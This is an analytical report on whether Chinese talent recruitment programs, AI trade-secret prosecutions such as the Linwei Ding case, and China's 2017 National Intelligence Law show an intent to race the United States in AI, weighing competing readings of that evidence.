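# Chinese Talent Programs and AI Espionage Prosecutions as Evidence of Intent to Race

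## What the evidence consists of and three ways to read it

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and officials in Washington commonly describe their relationship as a race. In the strict sense, a state is racing when it speeds up its AI effort in response to a rival's progress, to get ahead or stay ahead. Outsiders have to infer whether China intends to do this, largely from its conduct and laws. American officials and analysts often base that inference on three things: Chinese government programs that recruit scientists abroad, criminal cases over stolen AI and chip technology, and a Chinese law that obliges citizens and organizations to help the intelligence services.

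### The three bodies of evidence

A talent program is a government scheme that offers money, jobs or facilities to attract skilled people to the country, often scientists and engineers working abroad. China's best-known program is Thousand Talents, which the central government launched in 2008 and later merged into less public successors. Members of Congress usually present such programs as part of something larger. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), listed them beside state-directed hacking, blackmail and covert influence in a single "epic campaign", according to the committee's hearing transcript, *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026). According to a summary by the risk-data company Kharon, a House committee report describes several of the programs as designed to transfer sensitive technology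 to China.

The prosecutions involve two main crimes. Theft of trade secrets, under 18 U.S.C. § 1832, means taking commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and it requires no link to a foreign government. Economic espionage, under § 1831, means taking such secrets while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. Discussions of these prosecutions often include research-integrity cases, which concern undisclosed foreign funding or posts and involve no charge of stealing secrets. The central AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. A jury convicted him of both crimes in January 2026, but the judge set aside the espionage convictions in August. After the verdict, the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quoted Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI counterintelligence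 official, who placed the theft in a "high-stakes race to dominate the field of artificial intelligence".

Americans cite Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) told the select committee on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, that the article leaves Chinese researchers in American AI laboratories "little choice" but to comply with Beijing's demands. Mahmood used Article 7 and the Ding verdict together in one argument about "the AI race". Mahmood also claimed that a meeting with Chinese intelligence officers sparked Ding's thefts, but nothing in the Justice Department release cited for this claim supports it.

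Mahmood supported the warning about insiders by saying that about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their undergraduate degrees in China. Ro Khanna, the select committee's senior Democrat, gave nearly the same figure at the June hearing, but used it to argue that Silicon Valley would not exist without these people.

The smuggling of export-controlled chips and distillation are often grouped with these three kinds of conduct. Distillation here means querying an American AI model in bulk, often through fraudulent accounts, and training a rival model on the answers. The House Select Committee on the CCP's April 2026 investigation, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, announced in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), treats both as theft alongside the Ding case. The committee concluded that the growing volume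 of such conduct is a sign that China is "increasingly desperate" for restricted technology. It acknowledged that it was using "steal" in a broad strategic sense and that existing law does not clearly cover some of the conduct.

### What each reading predicts

An observation helps us choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer is equally likely to steal for his own start-up whether China is racing or merely catching up. Such a theft, however serious, would not change the odds between those explanations. If a written order from Beijing to obtain a rival's newest AI designs is five times as likely when China is racing, finding one multiplies the odds in favor of racing by five.

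**Deliberate racing.** On this reading, Chinese leaders are trying to beat the United States in AI, and their tools include recruitment, theft and legal compulsion. If so, central plans should compare China's position with America's, and funding and urgency should increase after American advances. Recruiters and thieves should favor frontier AI over whatever sells. Some court files should contain evidence of tasking, such as an official naming a target, paying for it or taking delivery. The effort should also continue after China catches up, because the aim is to lead.

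Those who hold this view can cite official American assessments. US intelligence agencies said in their 2025 threat assessment, as Dawn reported, that China was seeking to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030. The 2026 edition identifies China as "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Only the 2025 statement bears directly on intent, because it describes China's aim rather than its strength. The select committee also cites Xi Jinping, who told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, in April 2025 that China should master core AI technologies and build a hardware and software system under its own control. A state would want this if it were racing, but also if it feared being cut off from foreign suppliers, and the committee itself lists protection from foreign pressure among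 Beijing's motives.

One reading is **ordinary technology acquisition**. Many industrializing countries have obtained foreign know-how, legally and illegally, in order to catch up, regardless of how fast a rival was moving. If China is doing the same, the effort should be long-standing and extend well beyond AI. It should include lawful purchases, licenses and hiring as well as theft, and much of the profit should go to firms and individuals. Acquisition should be heaviest where Chinese industry is weak and should decline as the gap closes. Other countries at a similar stage of development should have comparable records.

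Some testimony offered as proof of a grand design also fits this pattern. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the June hearing that "no commercial area is out of bounds", agriculture included, and dated the campaign from China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. Shedd took this as evidence of a plan to dominate the global order, but catching up would also produce a wide range of targets and an early start. Lawful buying is large too. The select committee counted $38 billion of Chinese spending in 2024 on products and services from the major foreign makers of chip equipment. The committee also quoted Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, giving a reason for importing chips that fits both readings. Wei said the purpose is "to catch up better", and that catching up would eventually lead to running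 alongside "or even taking the lead".

**Inflated prosecutions.** This reading concerns the American record more than China. Investigators told to find Chinese espionage will look hardest at people with Chinese ties, and prosecutors may then charge more than they can prove. If so, dismissals and acquittals should be frequent, especially on counts that allege a foreign state's involvement, and many charges should concern disclosure forms. The most telling test would be whether thefts with a Chinese connection draw heavier charges than similar thefts without one.

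Some of the evidence comes from judges and defense lawyers. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 the judge in Ding's case said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it had another country been involved, though he indicated at the same hearing that he was unlikely to dismiss the espionage charges. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* reports that after a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a scientist accused of defrauding NASA over research grants, Hu's lawyer said a directive to seek out Chinese espionage had driven the FBI to concoct a crime. That is a defense lawyer's view of the FBI's motives, and the judge made a narrower finding, that there was no evidence Hu had intended to deceive NASA.

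Beijing accepts neither of the first two readings. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements came from long investment, independent innovation and open cooperation, and had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

More than one reading can be true at once. A real theft can have no connection to any government, and prosecutors can treat innocent people unjustly in the name of countering a real state program. Several participants in the June hearing combined readings this way. Khanna called it "undisputed" that China had stolen intellectual property from American manufacturers, but he also condemned the China Initiative, the Justice Department program of 2018 to 2022 that prioritized cases linked to China. John Yang, who heads the civil-rights group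 Asian Americans Advancing Justice, accepted that the security challenge was real but objected that most Initiative cases involved no espionage charge. The racing and ordinary acquisition readings are harder to combine because they differ on what sets the pace, though they may describe different periods or different people within the same country.

### Whose intent, and how much state

"China" in these arguments can refer to at least five actors. An individual engineer may want money, standing or a company of his own. A firm wants products and a return. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator that the United States sanctioned over the Ding case, had given Ding's company seed capital in exchange for an ownership stake, as incubators ordinarily do. A local government wants employers and skilled residents. The talent program Ding applied to belonged to the city of Shanghai, according to VOA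 Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The central government writes the national AI plans. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, recruits agents and collects secrets. A claim that the Chinese state is racing is a claim about the central government, and evidence about the other actors supports it only if something further connects that evidence to the central government.

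The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* makes the legal point that a "commercial recipient in China is not the government of China". But some firms and institutes are foreign instrumentalities, meaning that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or directs them. Shedd would go further and say the separation means little, because Beijing pursues a "whole-of-society strategy" whose collection is "decentralized but highly strategic". If that is right, an engineer who never met an official may still be serving Beijing's strategy. But on this view the absence of an order is almost no evidence against state involvement, so its defenders need other evidence for it, such as documents in which officials set the rewards that thieves then pursue.

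State involvement in a theft comes in three degrees, shown here with invented examples:

- State-directed: an intelligence officer pays an engineer to copy the design files of a particular chip.
- State-encouraged: a city advertises grants for returning engineers with advanced know-how, and an engineer copies an employer's files to win one.
- Private: an engineer copies the files to found a company and get rich, and no official knows of it.

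A state-directed theft is direct evidence of what some official wanted. A state-encouraged theft is evidence about the incentives officials created, though they may have hoped only for honest applicants. A private theft is evidence of the thief's aims and perhaps a buyer's.

These degrees do not correspond to the two crimes. A conviction under the economic espionage statute depends on what the thief intended or knew, so an engineer who steals designs to give to a Chinese ministry could be guilty of it even if no official asked for them. A theft that officials did prompt may end in a conviction for theft of trade secrets alone if prosecutors cannot prove what the thief intended or knew.

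### Timeline, 2008 to 2026

- 2008: China launches Thousand Talents.
- May 2015: China's cabinet, the State Council, issues Made in China 2025, a plan for advanced manufacturing.
- June 2017: China adopts the National Intelligence Law.
- July 2017: The State Council publishes its national AI plan.
- November 2018: The US Justice Department starts the China Initiative.
- September 2021: A federal judge acquits Anming Hu.
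- February 2022: The Justice Department ends the China Initiative.
- May 2022 to April 2023: Ding uploads Google's confidential files to a personal account.
- Late 2023: Ding applies to the Shanghai talent program and, in December, downloads the files and resigns from Google.
- March 2024: Prosecutors indict Ding.
- February 2025: A new indictment charges Ding with seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.
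- January 29, 2026: A jury convicts Ding on all 14 counts.
- August 20, 2026: Judge Vince Chhabria sets aside the seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit, and upholds the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).
- September 1, 2026: Chhabria sentences Ding to a year in prison less one day, as reported by Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.
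- October 19, 2026: The United States sanctions Ding's company, MiraclePlus and three related entities. By then the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing the theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

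## How Chinese talent recruitment programs work and what they have achieved

Chinese ministries were paying scientists to come home long before there was talk of an AI race. In 1987 they began offering money to researchers educated abroad, and in 1994 the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research institute, started its Hundred Talents Plan, according to *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024), a study by the National Academies, the main American scientific advisory body. The programs were meant to reverse a brain drain. More than nine in ten of the Chinese nationals who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, according to *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from SCCEI, Stanford's center on the Chinese economy.

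The early programs disappointed the party leadership. According to *The Best are yet to Come* (Zweig, Kang and Wang, 2022), the Education Ministry's Changjiang Scholars program, begun in 1998, at first required recruits to return permanently, attracted too few people, and then made more room for those who came for part of the year. A coordinating group that the party created in 2003 also had limited success, and Thousand Talents was the next attempt.

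### Who ran Thousand Talents and how it recruited

Li Yuanchao launched the program in 2008 as head of the party's Organization Department, which oversees personnel decisions. A central party group for talent work was formally in charge. Li blamed the research culture of Chinese universities and institutes for keeping good people away, and called for faster promotion, more flexibility and a much more aggressive search for talent.

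To begin the search, city party committees listed the skills their area lacked. Education counselors in Chinese embassies and consulates compiled data on Chinese-born researchers nearby, identified those "inclined to return", and made plans to bring them back. China also recruited through overseas "talent-recruitment stations". The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, counted more than 600 of them, including 146 in the United States. *Turning the spotlight on China's global effort to recruit scientists* (2020), published on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, describes these stations as contracts under which a foreign-based association or company receives up to A$30,000 a year for its costs and a large bonus for each person it signs up. The National Academies, however, cite anecdotal evidence that personal ties worked better than any of this outreach.

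Candidates competed on their academic and professional records. The main program was for academics, executives and entrepreneurs under 55, and its youth branch, Young Thousand Talents, was for researchers under 40 with at least three years of postdoctoral work. Zweig and colleagues note that outside experts from around the world reviewed the applicants, which made selection tougher than in the Hundred Talents Plan, where the Chinese Academy of Sciences vetted applicants itself.

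The benefits for recruits depended on the track. The figures below come from the National Academies, except those for the youth branch, which Inside Higher Ed reported. One million yuan is about $140,000.

| Track | Time in China | Research money | Personal money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | At first, at least six months a year | 3.5 million yuan | 1 to 1.5 million yuan to settle in, plus 400,000 a year on top of salary |
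| Short-term | Two to three months a year | 500,000 yuan | 30,000 yuan for each month in China, plus an apartment |
| Young | Full-time move | 1 to 3 million yuan | 500,000 yuan |

Other tracks recruited entrepreneurs and senior foreign experts. The Harvard chemist Charles Lieber joined the track for foreign experts, and a jury later found him guilty of concealing his involvement.

Li believed that party mobilization would bring people back for good, and accepted a part-time, short-term track only when too few signed up. The track quickly became popular. It also worries American officials the most because, as the National Academies explain, a scientist who travels back and forth can carry knowledge to China every year and may set up a laboratory there that mirrors the American one, while someone who trains in the United States and then moves to China carries knowledge over only once.

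### What recruits owed in return

Much of a talent-program contract resembles an ordinary academic one. Universities everywhere offer laboratory funding and relocation allowances, and many help a spouse find work. In exchange, they expect recruits to teach, publish and supervise students. The Strategist, which is otherwise critical of the programs, acknowledges that many recruits sign with a Chinese university, leave their old job and move without breaking any rules.

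Other contract terms are unusual. *Threats to the U.S. Research Enterprise*, a 2019 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined Thousand Talents contracts and concluded that they could encourage members to lie on American grant applications, to run "shadow labs" in China that duplicated their American research, and in some cases to hand over intellectual property. Employers often require scientists to keep unpublished research confidential, but some of these clauses hid the job itself from a scientist's other employer. Universities normally claim inventions made in their own laboratories, whereas some of these contracts claimed work that an American agency had already paid for. The subcommittee's examples establish that such contracts existed, but not what share of recruits signed one.

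Many people failed to disclose links to Chinese recruitment programs at some universities. The Strategist reported that Texas A&M University found more than 100 staff members or visiting scholars with such links, of whom five had declared them. Some of the others may have kept quiet even if no contract required it.

In 2022 Congress wrote a list of objectionable terms into the CHIPS and Science Act, which defines a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". Under the definition in the U.S. Code, a program must meet two tests. The first is that a foreign government at any level, or an organization based in or tied to a foreign country, gives a person something of value (cash, research funds, travel, even an honorific title) in exchange for at least one of nine things:

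- transferring intellectual property or other nonpublic information without authorization;
- having to recruit others into the program;
- opening a laboratory or company, or taking a post, in breach of the terms of a federal research award;
- being unable to end the contract except in extraordinary circumstances;
- being restricted in carrying out a federal award, or having to do work that substantially duplicates it;
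- having to win funding from the foreign government, with the foreign institution as recipient;
- having to leave out an acknowledgment of the American employer or funder, against their rules;
- having to conceal the arrangement from them;
- having a conflict of interest or of commitment that breaks the terms of the award.

Under the second test, the sponsor must be a "foreign country of concern," an organization based in one, or an institution or program on certain Defense Department lists. The statute names China, North Korea, Russia and Iran, and lets the Secretary of State add others.

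Only the first of the nine conditions is about taking anything. The last could cover a professor who simply holds two jobs with conflicting demands, so a short-term Thousand Talents post might qualify as malign even if no secrets were passed on. Because of the second test, an undeclared summer job in Shanghai is generally malign, while the same job in Toronto would be an ordinary breach of disclosure rules. That may be a sensible way to protect research funds, but the label cannot serve as evidence that Chinese programs are worse than other countries', because that assumption is built into the law.

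The U.S. Code's *Malign foreign talent recruitment program prohibition* now requires everyone with a substantive role in a federally funded project to certify each year that they do not belong to such a program. Vanderbilt University's *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs Definitions* (2025) reproduces guidance that exempts giving talks, publishing, joining open international exchanges and advising foreign students. The National Academies interpret the rules as, in effect, banning federally funded researchers from joining any Chinese or Russian talent program.

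### Why cities and provinces run most of the programs

Most Chinese talent programs are local, although the best known, Thousand Talents, is national. CSET's *Chinese Talent Program Tracker*, a catalogue by a Georgetown University research center, lists 43 national programs and more than 200 local ones. The National Academies cite a 2019 count of 13 national and at least 183 local programs. The totals differ because programs merge, split and change names, so often that the US Defense Department has stopped updating its lists. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) estimated that the local programs may attract up to seven times as many scientists as the national ones.

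Local talent programs multiplied because the central government turned recruitment into a public competition. After 2008, cities came under pressure to announce how many returnees they would recruit. Beijing promised 500 within five years and Guangzhou 300. Jinan, an inland provincial capital, promised 150, which the National Academies consider beyond its capabilities, and sent officials to New York, Silicon Valley and Toronto to recruit. Missing a quota reportedly did not damage an official's career, so cities risked little by announcing a large one. Recruiting also extended beyond scientists, as when Shanghai used the financial crisis to seek 115 finance workers in New York, Toronto and Singapore.

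Government documents from Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, describe funding for both recruits and the employers that recommend them. Reuters' *China quietly recruits overseas chip talent as US tightens curbs* (2023), based on more than 500 government documents, reported that the province's Kunpeng Plan aimed to attract 200 technology experts in five years and had 48 by mid-2022. The city of Wenzhou may invest up to 200 million yuan (about $28 million) in each expert, including start-up funding and housing. Huzhou pays employers up to 1.5 million yuan when a candidate they recommended wins a place in a national program.

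Huzhou pays on acceptance, regardless of what the recruit later produces or even, as far as Reuters' account goes, whether the recruit arrives. Incentives like this reward volume. Consistent with this, nearby Zhuji had more than 200 applicants in 2022, but only eight of the previous year's successful candidates were actually back in China. Local officials under such a scheme have little reason to direct a theft, but also little reason to ask where an applicant's know-how came from, so a state-encouraged theft could happen without any official wanting one. The Shanghai program Ding applied to was a local program of this kind.

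### Who came back, and what difference it made

Thousand Talents had attracted 5,208 people by the end of 2015, according to figures from China's human resources ministry that Khang (2025), of the risk-intelligence company Strider, gave to a congressional commission. Chinese media put the total at about 8,000 in 2018. ASPI's *Hunting the phoenix* cites official statistics that almost 60,000 overseas professionals were recruited across all programs between 2008 and 2016. The ministry stopped publishing such totals around 2017. All these totals count recruits, and a recruit might spend only eight weeks a year in China.

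Many recruits joined part-time. About three quarters of the first 501 members of Thousand Talents were academics and researchers, and 73.5 percent of those, or roughly 275 people, were part-time. (The National Academies apply the percentage to all 501, but their source, Zweig and colleagues, gives it only for the academics.) Changjiang Scholars had a smaller share of part-time members, enrolling 1,991 people full-time and 845 part-time from 1998 to 2015. The Hundred Talents Plan dropped its part-time places around 2004 because too many recipients rarely turned up.

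Zweig and colleagues used résumés posted online by members of the three programs to compare recruits who kept their foreign jobs and worked in China part-time with those who returned full-time. They compared h-index (a researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each), the standing of the journals they published in, and papers per year. Around 2012 and 2013, the part-timers were clearly stronger. Some of that gap may come from the foreign post itself, which brings better networks and less of the relationship-building that takes up research time in China. Either way, the state was paying for full-time returns, but most of its best recruits came only part-time.

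The most careful study of a single program concerns the youth branch, whose members had to move for good. Shi, Liu and Wang published it in *Science* in 2023, and Stanford SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program* summarizes the design. They took the first four cohorts, selected between 2011 and 2013, and compared those who accepted with 73 people who had received an offer and turned it down. (Stanford's summary gives 399 accepters; Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023) gives 339.)

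Before the move, researchers who declined the offer had stronger records than those who accepted. They published 2.93 papers a year, compared with 2.39, and held $30,365 a year in research grants, compared with $4,439. Of those who declined, 89 percent already had a faculty post abroad, compared with 14 percent of those who accepted. Those who accepted still ranked in the top 15 percent of early-career researchers with Chinese surnames in the United States, while those who declined ranked in the top 10 percent. For most who accepted, the offer was a first chance to run a laboratory, and researchers who already had one mostly stayed abroad.

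For the second half of the study, the researchers matched each returnee with a scientist of similar education and early record who had stayed in academia overseas. After returning, the recruits published 27 percent more papers than their matches and 144 percent more as last author, the position conventionally given to the head of the laboratory. Once the researchers allowed for funding and team size, the returnees had 1.4 times as many last-author papers as their matches instead of 2.4 times, so money and staff account for around 70 percent of the excess. The matching does not account for ambition or family plans, and last authorship partly reflects who runs a laboratory. Still, it is fairly clear that the returnees published more because China gave them the independence that American universities were slow to offer young scientists.

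Scientists who returned to China more recently seem to be stronger researchers than those who returned earlier. A 2026 working paper by Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou (summarized by Stanford SCCEI) used publications in elite journals from 2003 to 2022 to track more than 1.2 million scientists. It identified ethnically Chinese authors by name and counted a return when an author's affiliation changed from overseas to China. Annual returns rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, with more than half of the total coming from the United States. Higher performers became relatively more likely to return, though almost all of this change came from chemistry. The quality of local scientists' work, measured by citations, rose about 8 percent in the year they first coauthored a paper with a returnee and about 15 percent by the third year after that.

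The paper covers everyone who returned, with or without a program, so nobody can credit the whole rise to recruitment money. It is also limited as evidence of a race because the journals it covers are in chemistry, physics and the life sciences, plus some general titles, while AI researchers publish mostly at computer science conferences. These studies measure China's success in rebuilding university science, most visibly in chemistry.

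### After 2018: Qiming, the K visa and the position in 2026

American investigators began scrutinizing Thousand Talents members in the late 2010s, and Beijing stopped promoting the program. According to the National Academies, Beijing merged five of the subprograms into a High-End Foreign Expert Recruitment Program in 2019. Reuters identified a different main successor, Qiming ("Enlightenment"), under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The two accounts are compatible, since several ministries recruit in parallel, but nobody outside the Chinese government has published a full overview of the programs.

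Qiming offers higher pay, with signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan, according to Reuters' sources. They said it recruits in sensitive fields such as semiconductors, and that most successful applicants have doctorates and studied at leading American universities. Qiming also discloses less, neither naming the people it selects nor appearing on central government websites. But Reuters found more than a dozen advertisements for it on LinkedIn and the Chinese site Zhihu, and one headhunter offered "diamonds, bags, cars, and houses" to anyone who referred a successful candidate. JST (2023), a survey of Chinese policy by Japan's science agency, lists Qiming alongside Thousand Talents under the name Enlightenment Plan.

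The secrecy could mean that China has something to hide, but it could also be a response to American investigations of earlier recruits. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some Chinese scientists, especially those with foreign citizenship or permanent residency, worried that joining a program could expose them to such investigations or limit their opportunities abroad. They said Chinese chip companies would in some cases offer these experts roles at their overseas operations. "Safer to have one foot in China, one foot out," one of them said. Others doubted that the programs would survive the next change of policy in Beijing. Thousands applied to Qiming and its associated programs, but how many came is unknown.

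China's chip industry clearly needed recruits. A Chinese government think tank and the national industry association had forecast a shortage of about 200,000 workers for 2023. In October 2022, the US government barred American citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chip production in China, and the industry lost some of the experts it already had.

Alongside this quiet channel, the central government opened a public one, the K visa for young foreigners in science and technology. Premier Li Qiang signed the decree creating it in August 2025, and applicants need no Chinese employer or inviting institution (China Daily, *China rolls out new visa type for young science talent*, 2025). Officials said a bachelor's degree can be enough (Shanghai Municipal Government, *K visa launched to attract STEM talent*, 2025). That is a far lower bar than the 2013 R visa, which was for high-end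 specialists in listed professions. The K visa took effect on October 1, 2025, but in mid-December it was still missing from the official visa center's list and from embassy websites, according to the column *Not China's H-1B* (QOSHE, 2025). The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China Launches New Visa Program to Attract Foreign Talent* describes the visa as technically open but short on practical detail, and notes that few foreigners ever gain permanent status in China.

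Chinese talent programs have always struggled to recruit foreigners. Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* noted that very few non-Chinese researchers used the youth track, and little had changed in AI by late 2026. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved the other way. It also described two years of new grants and visa openings. American policy may be doing more for Beijing than its own recruiters are. The Star's *Trump's H-1B crackdown is starting to drive tech talent back to India, China* (2026) reported that restrictions on the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, have begun to push technology workers back to China and India.

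Strider's *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan* describes the newest proposal, a "New Thousand Talents Program" that the city of Beijing would run to attract 1,000 top scientists, mainly from the United States and Europe, in AI and information technology, synthetic biology and advanced materials. The program has only been proposed, and Strider has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells protection against this kind of recruitment.

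### Recruitment schemes elsewhere

Other governments also recruit researchers from abroad. Zweig and colleagues describe the Chinese programs as one of many efforts by developing countries to reverse a brain drain, and cite research on a state-led effort in South Korea. Russia spent 86 billion rubles, about $1 billion, on a project begun in 2012 to lift five universities into the world's top 100, but missed that target. The project required the universities it funded to fill at least 10 percent of their faculty posts with foreigners. ITMO University in Saint Petersburg advertises a research professorship that pays a monthly salary and requires the professor to spend at least four months a year on site, set up a new laboratory, publish four articles and submit two applications for further funding. Several features that look suspicious in a Chinese contract therefore appear in a public brochure,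 although the comparison is less reassuring because Russia is also a country of concern.

Since 2025, US allies have also tried to recruit scientists from the United States. As the Trump administration cut research funding, Aix-Marseille University in France opened Safe Place for Science, a program for researchers leaving American institutions. In May 2025, the European Commission announced Choose Europe for Science, with €500 million for 2025 to 2027. US officials do not treat these programs as hostile acts, though they plainly share the aim of China's programs, which is to benefit from scientists a rival has trained.

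Chinese and European talent programs differ more in method than in motive. The Strategist points out that Chinese recruiters deal with individual researchers and bypass their institutions, which makes an arrangement easy to miss, and that they let people keep their old job while taking the new one. European schemes openly ask scientists to move. China has not managed to get its best emigrants to move back, and there would be much less to object to if it had.

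### What the design suggests about Beijing's aims

Beijing says it used Thousand Talents to build an innovation-driven economy and encourage the movement of talent, while respecting intellectual property, according to a Reuters report citing the state news agency Xinhua. The stated economic and recruitment goals are believable. Zweig, who has studied the programs for two decades, also says their original purpose was to create an innovative society, not to steal American technology. The breadth of the hiring supports that view. The 2019 successor program sought experts in health care, insurance, law, the arts and animal husbandry, which a government interested only in overtaking the United States in AI would have little reason to fund.

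The second half is harder to accept. ASPI argues that misconduct is "a feature" of the system and that Beijing has made no effort to stamp it out. It notes that the agency overseeing foreign experts has been implicated in espionage, and that intelligence officers used one Thousand Talents scholar to steal American aviation technology. These incidents are serious, but the programs had tens of thousands of recruits, and the incidents don't show what the typical contract was for. Still, if Beijing had wanted to prevent misconduct, it could have required recruits to disclose their participation to their American employers. The contracts that the Senate subcommittee examined instead discouraged disclosure. In 2015, Xi Jinping also described overseas students as a new focus of "United Front work", the party's system for winning influence outside its own ranks. That aim goes beyond economic development.

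Tolerating theft is still different from racing, and the timing of the programs matters most in judging whether China is racing. The programs took shape between 1987 and 2008 in response to emigration, and the short-term track began because too few people volunteered. The sharpest turn toward strategic technology came in 2019, when the successor program gave priority to "stranglehold" fields, the party's term for technologies that foreigners could cut off. Qiming's recruitment of chip engineers then continued as American controls tightened. Beijing was clearly reacting to the United States here, but more to American restrictions than to American advances in AI, and a country that only wanted secure supplies would have done much the same. The proposed Beijing city program is closer to what we would expect if China were racing, because it would seek AI scientists in the leading countries by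 name. If the central government funds it and recruitment in AI then grows faster than in the other listed fields, that would be real evidence of a race.

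## What China's National Intelligence Law requires and how far it reaches

China's legislature adopted the National Intelligence Law on June 27, 2017. The law relies on duty rather than the money and jobs that talent programs offer. Some American officials and analysts conclude that no theft by a Chinese engineer can be assumed to be private, because the state could always demand the engineer's help or the stolen files.

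### What the text requires

Article 7 requires every citizen and organization to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", as translated in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017). Under Article 14, intelligence agencies acting lawfully "may demand that concerned organs, organizations, or citizens provide needed support, assistance, and cooperation". People must also keep secret any intelligence work they learn about.

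The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) gives this power to three groups of agencies: the state security organs, the intelligence branches of the police, and military intelligence. They do not all report to the same people. Military intelligence reports only to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, according to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*.

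Article 10 allows the intelligence agencies to work both in China and abroad. The law is less clear about what information they may seek. Article 2 lists broad purposes, including the "sustainable development" of the economy and society. Article 11 is narrower. It directs the agencies to collect information about conduct that foreigners carry out, direct, fund or join in, where that conduct endangers China's national security and interests.

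Officers with the right approvals and papers may enter restricted places, question people and examine files. They may also requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, but must return them and pay compensation. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs lawful intelligence work risks a warning, up to 15 days' detention, discipline at work, or prosecution if the conduct amounts to a crime. Tanner notes that the law neither defines obstruction nor distinguishes it from failing to help. An engineer who declined a request could not tell from the text whether that was an offense.

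Several of the law's articles encourage cooperation. The state promises to honor people who make major contributions, protect helpers and their close relatives who are in danger, resettle those who need it, and compensate people who lose property by helping. Agencies may also set up "cooperative relations" with individuals and entrust work to them. These provisions suggest that the intelligence services do not expect to rely on compulsion alone.

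The law also limits the agencies on paper. They must respect human rights (Article 8) and may not exceed their powers or leak trade secrets (Article 19). Officers who violate the Article 19 limits face punishment (Article 31). Article 27 lets anyone report abuses and bans retaliation. But Tanner found no procedure for suspending an improper demand or challenging it in court, and a company might be able to complain only to the agency that made the demand. A May 2017 draft named "enterprises" among those required to assist. The final law uses only the vaguer "organizations", but Tanner doubted that the change would give foreign businesses much relief.

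### Related duties in other laws

China's 2014 Counter-Espionage Law already required organizations to prevent and stop espionage against China. The legislature revised the law in 2023, keeping a duty to assist and broadening the definition of espionage. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), the American government's counterintelligence office, said the definition had previously covered state secrets and intelligence but now extended to any documents, data or materials related to national security interests. The center warned that China's security laws "may also compel" Chinese employees of American firms in China to assist Chinese intelligence efforts.

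The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, is more specific. Article 35 requires organizations and individuals to cooperate when police or state security officers obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes, but the officers must first go through "strict approval procedures" (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2021). DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* suggested that the approval requirement might be a step toward limiting the broad power in Article 14 of the intelligence law. The final version kept the requirement, but Article 35 does not specify who must approve a request, and it gives companies no way to contest one.

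A company that refuses such a request faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $70,000), and the managers responsible face smaller fines. Article 36 of the same law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. In serious cases, the fine for doing so can reach 5 million yuan, ten times the maximum for refusing a request from Chinese security services.

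Under that prohibition, a company that holds stolen files on a server in Shanghai, or messages from an official who asked for them, cannot lawfully give either to an American court unless Beijing agrees. American espionage trials therefore depend heavily on evidence found outside China, and a lack of proof that officials were involved is somewhat weaker evidence that they weren't than it would be if courts could also obtain evidence held in China.

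### Does the law oblige people to spy?

Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese policing and security, argued that the law moved citizens' obligations from intelligence "defense" to "offense". The 2014 law mainly required people to help stop foreign spies, while the 2017 law requires them to support China's own intelligence-gathering. Tanner also stressed that the text does not define "intelligence" or explicitly allow anyone to refuse. Article 2 ties intelligence work to Xi Jinping's "comprehensive" idea of national security, which includes economic and technological matters.

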